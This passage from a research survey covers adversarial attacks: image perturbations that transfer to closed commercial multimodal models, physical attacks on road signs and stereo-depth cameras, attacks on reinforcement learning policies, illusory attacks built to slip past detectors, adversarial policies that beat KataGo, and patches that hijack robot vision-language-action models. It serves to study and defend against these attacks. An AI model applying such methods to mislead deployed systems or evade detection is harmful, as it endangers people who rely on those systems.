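Using several encoders greatly improves transfer, just as attacking several classifiers at once improves transfer between classifiers. The attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used three versions of CLIP and succeeded on 44.5% of images with GPT-5.4 and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.6. With a single encoder, the rates were 6% and 23%.

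Features of the whole image capture its general subject but lose detail, so recent attacks also align the features of small patches. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) groups each image's patches into ten clusters and matches the clusters of the altered photograph to similar ones in the goal image, giving less weight to clusters without a good match. At each step, the attack also averages the gradient over five copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance. Yuan and colleagues align the patch features that vary most sharply across the image and smooth the pixel gradient to remove fine detail that may be specific to one encoder.

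Both groups used an L∞ budget of 16/255, 300 steps and 1,000 pairs of photographs. The commercial model captioned both the altered photograph and the goal image, and GPT-4o rated the captions' similarity from 0 to 1. Jia and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.5 as a success, which their instructions to GPT-4o define as captions that describe the same subject. The table shows their success rates, including those for the 2025 attacks M-Attack and FOA-Attack.

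| Target model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 29.6% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 35.0% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 58.1% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 34.0% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 81.2% |

GPT-4o seldom mistakes unrelated captions for similar ones, since two weaker attacks averaged success rates of only 0.1% and 0.6% across six commercial models. But the score does not show whether the caption also mentions what was really in the photograph, or how the model would do on a task such as choosing a label from a list.

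Jia and colleagues tuned several of the attack's settings, such as the number of clusters, on six commercial models, including the first four in the table. This gave them feedback that a pure transfer attack would not have. The attack's average success rate was 85.5% on the 100 pairs used for tuning and 75.0% on the full 1,000. The fairest test is therefore the one they ran in August 2026 on five newer models, including the last three in the table. The average there was 66.7%, so the tuning does not explain most of the attack's success.

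These results are stronger evidence of shared weaknesses than the error rates on cloud services, because general damage to a photograph is unlikely to make a model describe a specific different scene. Image attacks failed to transfer between multimodal models in the earlier studies that Gupta and colleagues discuss, but those failures may have been due to the attacks as much as the models. Companies do not publish how their models process images, so outsiders cannot check whether the models use encoders similar to the public ones.

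Yuan and colleagues found that switching on the models' reasoning modes made little difference to the attack, which still succeeded 46.1% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 74.0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the attack corrupts the model's perception before reasoning begins.

Jia and colleagues also measured the effect of preprocessing, a hidden cause of failed attacks, by altering the images before submitting them. On the same 100 pairs, JPEG compression reduced the average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood reduced it to 60.5%. A service that smooths its images could therefore look considerably more robust than one that does not, even if both run the same model.

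### Do attackers need an invisible change?

All these attacks limit the size of the perturbation, although people notice many perturbations of 16/255. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned whether real attackers face such a limit. They objected to defence papers that cite security as their motive but never identify an attacker who has to keep the change small.

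They sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| An undetectable change to an input the attacker did not choose | The usual assumption in defence papers |
| Any change that preserves the content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks or sounds ordinary | A disguise, or an advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
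| Anything that still does its job | Malware |
| Anything at all | A command to a voice assistant when the attacker does not care who hears it |

Someone who illegally streams a sports match must get past software that compares streams with copyrighted broadcasts. Viewers want to watch the match, so they will tolerate obvious changes. Gilmer and colleagues report that pirates make such changes, for example by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Pirates need neither a gradient nor a source model to do this.

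Attackers also tend to need less secrecy than it first appears. A hidden command to a voice assistant needs to be in a natural-sounding recording only if someone is listening and the assistant does not confirm the command aloud. Even then, the recording only has to sound harmless. Its distance from an original does not matter, because the listener has no original to compare it with.

Gilmer and colleagues also consider whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If an attacker's method does not depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. This is partly true of transfer attacks computed on public encoders, because a company can download the same encoders and run the same attacks. A high success rate against the current model may therefore not last, although an attacker can also change the encoders or the method.

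Their evidence about real attackers is thin. They describe their scenarios as sketches, and piracy is only one kind of crime. But they ask little of defence papers, since a paper that claims to improve security should be able to name at least one plausible attacker its defence would stop.

### Road signs and stereo cameras

Attacks on physical objects test this argument because the attacker has to alter the object itself rather than a digital file. In early work on road signs, Papernot and colleagues altered a digital image of a stop sign so that a network classified it as a yield sign, and suggested that someone might do the same to a real sign with stickers or paint. Between 64% and 69% of their adversarial examples transferred to a sign classifier they had trained themselves, at a perturbation budget of 0.3. A sticker could exceed that budget, but it would have to work from different distances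 and in different light.

Some physical attacks aim to be invisible. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes lighting a sign with flickering LEDs. People see steady light, but the camera records an image row by row, so the flicker appears as stripes. The simpler version of the attack cannot control which wrong sign the car recognises. The targeted version needs a sensor clipped to the power wire of the car's camera, so the attacker must have access to the car. The stripes in the camera's image need not be small, so a change can be invisible to a bystander and still far exceed the norm bound.

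Other attacks are visible. The University of Florida announcement *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a study in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking.

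The system used a stereo camera, which estimates distance from two lenses side by side. It finds the same point in both images and measures how far the point has shifted between them. Nearer objects shift more:

distance = focal length × spacing between the lenses / shift

In a stereo camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 0.3 metres apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images. If the object carries a pattern that repeats every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match almost as well, so the camera may estimate its distance as 15 or 7.5 metres.

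An attacker can exploit this ambiguity without access to the model, and the pattern works on conventional algorithms as well as neural networks. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, pointed out that the ambiguity also occurs without an attacker, for instance with the evenly spaced bars of a fence. Her team tested several sensors, algorithms and models and found the weakness in all of them, but the university's announcement gives no success rates.

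A repeated pattern does not always fool a depth-estimation system, so the pattern's design evidently matters. In *DepthVanish* (2025), the system estimated that a patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7.1 metres away when it was actually 7 metres away. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) lists repetition as one of three properties that make a patch effective, along with densely spaced gaps and sharp detail.

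The attacker can also cover the whole object or alter the camera. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), a camouflage texture that blends an object into its background led a full driving system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratch on one lens of a commercial stereo camera made a surface 21 metres away appear about 2 metres away. Adversarial training did not stop the scratch attack, because the researchers could design a new scratch against the retrained model.

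Most of these cases support the argument of Gilmer and colleagues. The attackers use projectors, textures and scratches, and their task does not require a perturbation with a small L∞ or L2 norm. The flickering sign is a partial exception because its attacker wants to avoid notice, but a norm on pixel values does not measure how noticeable the sign is. The tests took place in simulations, on test vehicles or with separate cameras, so they show that these attacks are possible but not whether criminals use them.

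### The norm bound as a minimum test

The norm bound is defensible even if real attackers ignore it, because a classifier that errs after an invisible change is unreliable whether or not anyone would profit from the error. On this view, the norm bound is a minimum test of reliability, and the attacker is only a way to find errors that random testing would miss.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are reasons other than security to study small perturbations, and they note that learned models can fail in ways that ordinary test data do not reveal. Such failures matter even when nobody intends harm, as with the fence that confuses a stereo camera.

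However, a minimum test has to be one that a good model could be expected to pass, and it is doubtful that the captioning studies' perturbation bound of 16/255 meets that condition. This defence also justifies only measuring robust accuracy, not calling a model secure because its robust accuracy is high.

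## Attacks on policies that act over time

A robot controller or a game-playing program makes a long series of choices, each of which changes the situation it faces next, whereas a classifier's answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Attacks on classifiers also work against such systems, but it is less clear what counts as an error, and the size of each perturbation is a poorer guide to whether anyone would notice the attack.

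### Rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, such as a video frame, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that is higher for better outcomes. The policy, π, is the rule that maps observations to actions, and here it is a neural network. Many policies assign a probability to each action, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities.

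Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the return as the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. When testing a trained policy, researchers usually report the undiscounted total reward, which ranges from −21 to 21 in the video game Pong.

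According to the survey by Wu and colleagues, an attacker can tamper with the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions or the policy. Perturbing the observations is the closest equivalent to an adversarial example.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave a formal description of this attack. They started from the Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They added an adversary ν, which acts at every step:

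1. The environment is in a true state s.
2. The adversary shows the policy a perturbed state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s).
3. The policy chooses an action based on ν(s).
4. The environment moves to its next state, which depends on that action and on the true state s.

In their experiments, B(s) contains every point within L∞ distance ε of s, so the norm bound applies separately at each step. They give the example of a car with a false GPS reading. A policy that relies on the reading may steer the car into a wall, although the reading does not change where the car is.

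This definition avoids a problem with classifiers, which is that a perturbation can change the correct answer, for example by turning a picture of a 3 into a real 7. A false reading cannot change where the car is, so the best action stays the same. However, a false reading can make two situations indistinguishable. Suppose a robot has to turn left at junction A and right at junction B, with a reward of 1 for the correct turn, and an attacker can make either junction look like the other. The table shows each policy's reward under the worst attack.

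| Policy | Reward at A | Reward at B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the observation | 0 | 0 |
| Always turn left | 1 | 0 |
| Always turn right | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No policy here is best at both junctions, and no deterministic policy matches or beats the coin at both. Zhang and colleagues proved that state-adversarial processes can have both properties, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state. Their proof covers only policies that use just the current observation. A robot that remembered its route might be able to tell the junctions apart.

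The attacker's problem is easier. Once the policy is fixed, it is just another part of the attacker's environment, and the lowest value V that an attack can force satisfies

V(s) = minimum over s′ in B(s) of the average of [ r + γV(next state) ]

where the policy acts on s′ but the environment moves on from s. An attacker can therefore use reinforcement learning to find a strong attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes a defence that trains the agent and such an attacker in turn.

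### How small errors add up

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the one-step gradient attack FGSM to game-playing policies. Because a reinforcement learning agent is not given a list of correct actions, they replaced the correct label with the action that the policy itself preferred, assuming that a well-trained policy usually chooses well.

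Changing that action does not always do harm. If the ball in Pong is at the far side of the screen, it hardly matters which way the paddle moves. An attack may therefore change many actions but lower the return very little, so researchers measure attacks by how much the return falls.

Rare errors can also greatly reduce a policy's return. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point per step for up to 1,000 steps, and an attack gives it a 0.1% chance of falling at each step. It will fall in 63% of episodes, and its average return will drop from 1,000 to about 630. A classifier that misclassified an additional 0.1% of its images would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

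Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. If no permitted perturbation can change the probability of any set of actions by more than D, an attack can lower the discounted return by at most

2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · r_max · D

where r_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The factor in front of D is large. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is about 19,800, although the return itself cannot exceed 100. The bound therefore guarantees something only if D is below about half a percentage point. It is more useful as a reason to train policies whose actions change little when the observation does.

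### Choosing when to attack

An attacker who can perturb any of the L observations in an episode has 2^L ways of choosing which ones. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argued that perturbing all of them wastes effort and makes detection more likely. They proposed attacking only when the policy has a strong preference:

max over actions of π(a | s) − min over actions of π(a | s) ≥ β

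If a Pong policy gives "up" a probability of 0.90 and the two other moves 0.05 each, the difference between the most and least likely moves is 0.85, and the ball is probably close to the paddle. If the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the difference is 0.01 and the attacker waits. The attacker acts only when the difference exceeds the threshold β, so a higher β means fewer attacks.

At each chosen step, the attack used Carlini and Wagner's method to make the policy take the action it had ranked lowest. The L∞ perturbations were about 0.007, or nearly two brightness levels. On average across five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the score as much as attacking every step. A threat model for policies therefore has to state separate limits on the size of each perturbation and the number of perturbed steps.

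Lin and colleagues also tried to steer the agent to a particular state. They trained a model to predict future video frames, sampled 2,000 sequences of actions, and kept the 400 whose predicted outcomes came closest to the goal. They repeated this search around the best sequences, perturbed the current frame so that the policy would take the first planned action, then planned again from the new state. In three of the five games, the attack reached more than 70% of the goals that were less than 40 steps away. It did worse in two games with many randomly moving enemies, where the frame predictions were less accurate. The experiment shows that an attacker can steer an agent, but it doesn't show that disastrous states are usually within reach, because the goals were states that random play had reached.

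A real attacker would also have to alter the policy's input while the game is running. Atari policies typically take the last four frames as input, and three of these are already in the agent's memory when the newest one arrives, so an attack that alters all four has to rewrite that memory. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, avoided this by computing one perturbation in advance and adding it to every frame. Their attacks reduced returns by up to 100% at an L∞ budget of 0.01, and adding the perturbation took about 0.027 milliseconds. A game at 60 frames per second leaves nearly 17 milliseconds per frame, so an earlier attack that took 1.8 milliseconds would also have been fast enough. The bigger practical gain is that the attacker doesn't have to change the stored frames. The attacker still needs a copy of the policy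 to compute the perturbation.

### Training policies to resist attacks

Adversarial training, the standard defence for classifiers, can ruin a policy. Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk or hop with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps, and tested two defences. One attacked the agent during half of its training steps. The other added a regulariser, a penalty on how far any perturbation within the budget could move the policy's action. The table shows average returns without an attack and under the most damaging of five attacks, with L∞ budgets of 0.05 to 0.075 on normalised sensor values.

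| Robot | Training | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | Ordinary | 3,168 | 733 |
| | Attacks on half the steps | 174 | 42 |
| | Regulariser | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker (two legs) | Ordinary | 4,620 | 914 |
| | Attacks on half the steps | −11 | −12 |
| | Regulariser | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | Ordinary | 5,271 | 884 |
| | Attacks on half the steps | 234 | 98 |
| | Regulariser | 6,624 | 6,074 |

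One likely reason adversarial training failed is that a reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data, whereas an image classifier trains on the same photographs however badly it performs. If attacks make the robot fall early in most episodes, it gets little experience of walking well.

The choice of attack matters as much here as it does for classifiers. The ordinary hopper earned 2,915 points under random noise, 1,799 under an attack guided by the agent's own estimates of future reward, and 779 under an attack that first learned better estimates. Testing the policy with only the weaker of these two attacks would have overstated its return under attack by more than a factor of two.

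For Atari policies, Zhang and colleagues also computed certificates, which guarantee that no perturbation of up to 1/255 can change a particular action. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) reports that a Carlini–Wagner attack overcame this defence within the same bound. The two results are compatible because the certificates cover only some of the actions in an episode, and Korkmaz counted any change of action as a success. But the attack shows that it is misleading to call the policy as a whole "certified".

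Korkmaz also found that the defence both reduced the policy's weaknesses and moved them. The smallest perturbations that changed a defended policy's action had more broad, smooth patterns and less fine detail. In another test, Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how much worse the resulting action was by the policy's own estimate. In the game RoadRunner, the ordinary policy was most sensitive to a part of the screen that the player can never enter, and the defended policy was sensitive to a different part.

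### Transfer between policies

Huang and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between policies trained for the same game. Two such policies could have less in common than two classifiers trained on the same photographs, because each agent's early choices affect what it sees later. Even a different random starting point leads to different training data. The researchers trained policies for four Atari games with three algorithms. DQN estimates the return of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, while TRPO and A3C adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

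The attacks transferred between policies. They did the most damage when the attacker had the target policy itself, less when they were computed on a policy from another training run of the same algorithm, and least when they were computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm. Even then, they significantly reduced the score in most of the games, especially when larger perturbations were allowed.

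The white-box attacks often cut the score by half or more with an L∞ budget of only 0.001. That budget is a quarter of one brightness level, so rounding the frame to an ordinary image format would erase the perturbation. An attacker would have to change the pixel values inside the agent's software, after any rounding.

Perturbations with a limit on the total size of all changes (the L1 norm) transferred best. For most combinations of game and algorithm, they worked nearly as well across algorithms as in a white-box attack. Such a perturbation changes a few pixels a lot. In Pong, it added a fake ball below the real one, which should mislead any policy that follows the ball. This kind of transfer therefore does not require the policies to share patterns that people cannot see.

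Transfer between policies can be very lopsided. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) looked for small shifts in a simulated robot's position, joint angles or speed that would later make it fall. This attack moves the robot itself, as a bump in the ground might, rather than falsifying its sensor readings, so the state-adversarial process does not cover it. They collected the shifted states for hoppers trained with three algorithms, including A2C, a close relative of A3C, and then started the other hoppers from the same states.

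| Policy under test | Other policy whose adversarial states it starts from | Share that make it fall |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | PPO | 98% |
| A2C | TRPO | 97% |
| PPO | A2C | 13% |
| PPO | TRPO | 23% |

Gradient alignment alone could not explain this difference, because the cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions. The PPO policy may be steadier, since random shifts of the same size made it fall 0.41% of the time, compared with 1.29% for the A2C policy. Most of the falls were avoidable, because a backup controller that Xiong and colleagues trained to take over in dangerous states prevented 91% to 98% of the attacks on the three hoppers from succeeding. Among four-legged robots, more than 78% of the states found for one policy worked on every other policy, while transfer between policies for a two-legged runner was generally lower.

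Perturbations can transfer between games. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, computed a perturbation from a single frame and added it to every frame of another episode of the same game or a different one. The L2 budget was small enough that random noise with the same L2 norm had little effect. The table shows the loss of score as a percentage of the loss from always taking the worst action. The first two columns of results come from an elastic-net attack, which concentrates the perturbation on fewer pixels than Carlini and Wagner's method.

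| Game | Same game, elastic-net | Different game, elastic-net | Different game, Carlini–Wagner | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 76.4% | 49.6% | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| RoadRunner | 96.1% | 81.6% | 91.9% | 2.7% |
| JamesBond | 61.2% | 91.0% | 30.4% | 3.8% |
| CrazyClimber | 98.0% | 99.3% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| TimePilot | 51.7% | 31.2% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| Pong | 100.0% | 94.6% | 96.6% | 4.5% |

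Korkmaz concludes that the games share non-robust features, the useful but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues proposed for photographs. The elastic-net results fit this idea, but with the Carlini–Wagner attack, perturbations from another game had no more effect than noise in three of the six games. The policies also had similar networks and training methods. Attacks transferred better between the deepfake detectors that Mamede and colleagues studied when the detectors shared an architecture, so similar networks could partly explain the transfer between games.

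A constant perturbation can do more damage than one tailored to each frame. In JamesBond, the elastic-net attack lowered the agent's score by only 9.8% when Korkmaz computed a new perturbation at every step, but a fixed perturbation lowered it by 61.2% because it kept pushing the policy towards the same action. This stopped the player from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

Perturbations computed from ordinary policies also lowered the scores of policies trained with the regulariser of Zhang and colleagues. When both policies played the same game, the perturbations reduced the score by 39.7% in RoadRunner, 75.8% in BankHeist and 100% in Pong.

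### Perturbations that break the laws of motion

A sequence of frames can be implausible even when the change to each frame is small. Suppose a sensor reports the angle of a balanced pole 50 times a second, and an attacker can change each reading by up to 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. If one reading is 0.05 radians too high and the next is 0.05 too low, a still pole appears to turn 0.1 radians in a fiftieth of a second. This is 5 radians per second, or nearly a full turn every second, which is an impossible movement even though each reading is plausible. Studies that ask people to compare still images cannot test whether a sequence is believable.

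Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, proposed limiting how detectable the whole sequence is. Let P be the probability distribution over the sequences of observations and actions that an agent would normally experience, and Q the distribution under attack. The attacker minimises the agent's return subject to

KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ k

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), is the average of ln(P/Q) over sequences drawn from P. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and then no statistical test can tell them apart better than guessing. A larger k allows more harmful attacks but makes them easier to detect.

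A simplified version of the example has a single step. The environment starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the agent earns 1 point for the action that suits the state. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the expected return from 1 to 0. But the agent then observes state 1 two thirds of the time instead of one third, a divergence of 0.23. It would notice this change after enough episodes. A more careful attacker always lies in state 1 but lies only half the time in state 2. The agent then observes state 1 in 1/3 of episodes, as it would without an attack, and its expected return still falls to 1/3.

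In longer episodes, the false observations must also respond to the agent's actions as real ones would. An attacker can do this by showing the agent a false but plausible starting state, such as a mirror image of the real one, and then simulating how that state would develop. The agent controls the simulation well while the real system goes wrong. The attacker must know how the environment behaves and be able to replace the observations completely, which is far more power than adding a faint pattern to an image requires.

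Franzmeyer and colleagues tested learned illusory attacks on four simulated control tasks, with a fairly large perturbation budget of 0.2. Existing defences helped little at that size. Randomised smoothing, for example, improved returns under attack by 15% on average, compared with 61% at a budget of 0.05. A detector trained on normal episodes, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, caught standard attacks nearly every time but rarely caught the illusory ones. Standard attacks did more damage when detection was ignored, but illusory attacks performed better when the researchers counted every detected attack as a failure.

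They also showed videos of two of the tasks to ten people who were unfamiliar with such attacks. Participants recognised most of the standard attacks as suspicious, but they flagged illusory attacks about as often as normal episodes, with no statistically significant difference. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that people cannot detect illusory attacks. The tasks used short lists of sensor values, so it is unclear how easily an attacker could fake a consistent stream of camera images.

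Tekgul and Marchal propose a detector that instead looks for changes in the distribution of the agent's actions. They report that it detects all previously known perturbation attacks on policies as well as their own. Such a detector should easily find a fixed perturbation that keeps pushing a policy towards the same action, as in JamesBond.

### Opponents that only act in the world

Most attackers cannot edit what another agent observes. A pedestrian can affect a self-driving car's camera image only by moving in front of the car. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether ordinary movement is enough for an attack. No norm bound applies here, because the agent's observations are accurate.

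The experiments used simulated contests between two robots whose policies had trained against each other for at least 680 million steps. One policy stayed fixed as the victim while a new opponent trained against it for 20 million steps, with rewards only for winning. The opponent had no access to the victim's parameters.

In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker. The blocker trained as an adversary fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up. The runner could have run past it but usually stumbled. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by fixing its reported position at a typical starting value. The table shows how often the blocker won.

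| | Ordinary blocker | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Runner observes the blocker's position | 47% | 86% |
| Blocker's position hidden | 78% | 1% |

Hiding the opponent's position from the runner made the runner worse against an ordinary blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary therefore won through what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time, so unusual behavior alone was not enough to win.

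Further training against the adversary protected the runner only from that opponent. When the researchers repeated the attack, they found a new adversary that beat the retrained runner by physically tripping it. Because this adversary won in a different way, they suggest that repeated retraining might protect against a range of adversaries.

Such adversaries can also transfer. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained five robots to load boxes onto a cart while a simulated person walked about on the other side of a road that neither could cross. The person had no bearing on the task, yet some adversaries made a robot freeze by loitering near the edge of the map. One of them lowered the return of a robot it had never trained against by 6.05 points, although a perfect run earns only 6. (Robots lose points for wasting time.)

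The robots had originally trained beside a person who took random steps and so rarely strayed far. When Lim and Soh trained them beside one who walked further in each direction, the effect disappeared, and no robot averaged less than 5.27 points against any adversary in the test. In this small world, the weakness came from gaps in the training data. Such gaps would be much harder to fill where people can do many more things.

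The board game Go provides a harder test, because the best programs are far stronger than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that beats KataGo, one of the strongest programs, by leading it to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group. The attack worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy and used it without a computer to beat several other superhuman programs. The weakness is therefore unlikely to be specific to one network's parameters.

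KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports two rounds of new attacks. A retrained adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The developers added examples of this attack to KataGo's training, but another variant won 56% of games against the May 2024 version when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. These win rates are lower than those against the undefended program, so the training helped, but KataGo still had not learned to handle ring-shaped groups in general, although people find the positions easy.

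### Patches that mislead robots

The newest targets are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction such as "put the cup on the plate" and output a robot's movements. Developers usually build them from pretrained models that process images and text, so two robots from different companies may share much of their training. Shared training made attacks more likely to transfer between the deepfake detectors.

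Attacks on these models often use a patch, a printed pattern that the robot's camera can see. A patch can be as conspicuous as a poster, so the norm bounds for faint perturbations do not apply. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) presents universal patches that transfer between models, and *RefCloth* (2026) puts the pattern on a tablecloth.

*VLA-Hijack* (2026) proposes that these models all have to find the robot's own arm in the image before they can plan a movement. Its patch exploits this step by drawing the model's attention away from the real arm and imitating a second one. Across 12 models, robots failed at 63.68% of their tasks on average. That figure may include tasks they would have failed anyway, but earlier attacks in the same comparison reached only about 18% to 21%, so the new patch probably caused most of the failures. The evaluation used a "real-to-sim" setting, and a printed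 patch may not work as well on a physical robot.

If the researchers are right about the shared step, that step would explain why one patch works on models with different architectures. This explanation differs from gradient alignment or overlapping directions inside a network because it concerns what the task requires of any model that controls an arm by sight. Attacks on one particular object or task don't have the advantage of targeting a shared step. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) points out that they may need detailed knowledge of the task and its objects, which could limit how well they transfer.

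The defence in that November 2026 paper compares the camera image with proprioception, the robot's internal sense of where its joints are. Like the detectors for illusory attacks, it checks for contradictions rather than large changes to an image. A phantom arm in the camera image would conflict with the joint sensors' readings unless the attacker could falsify those too.
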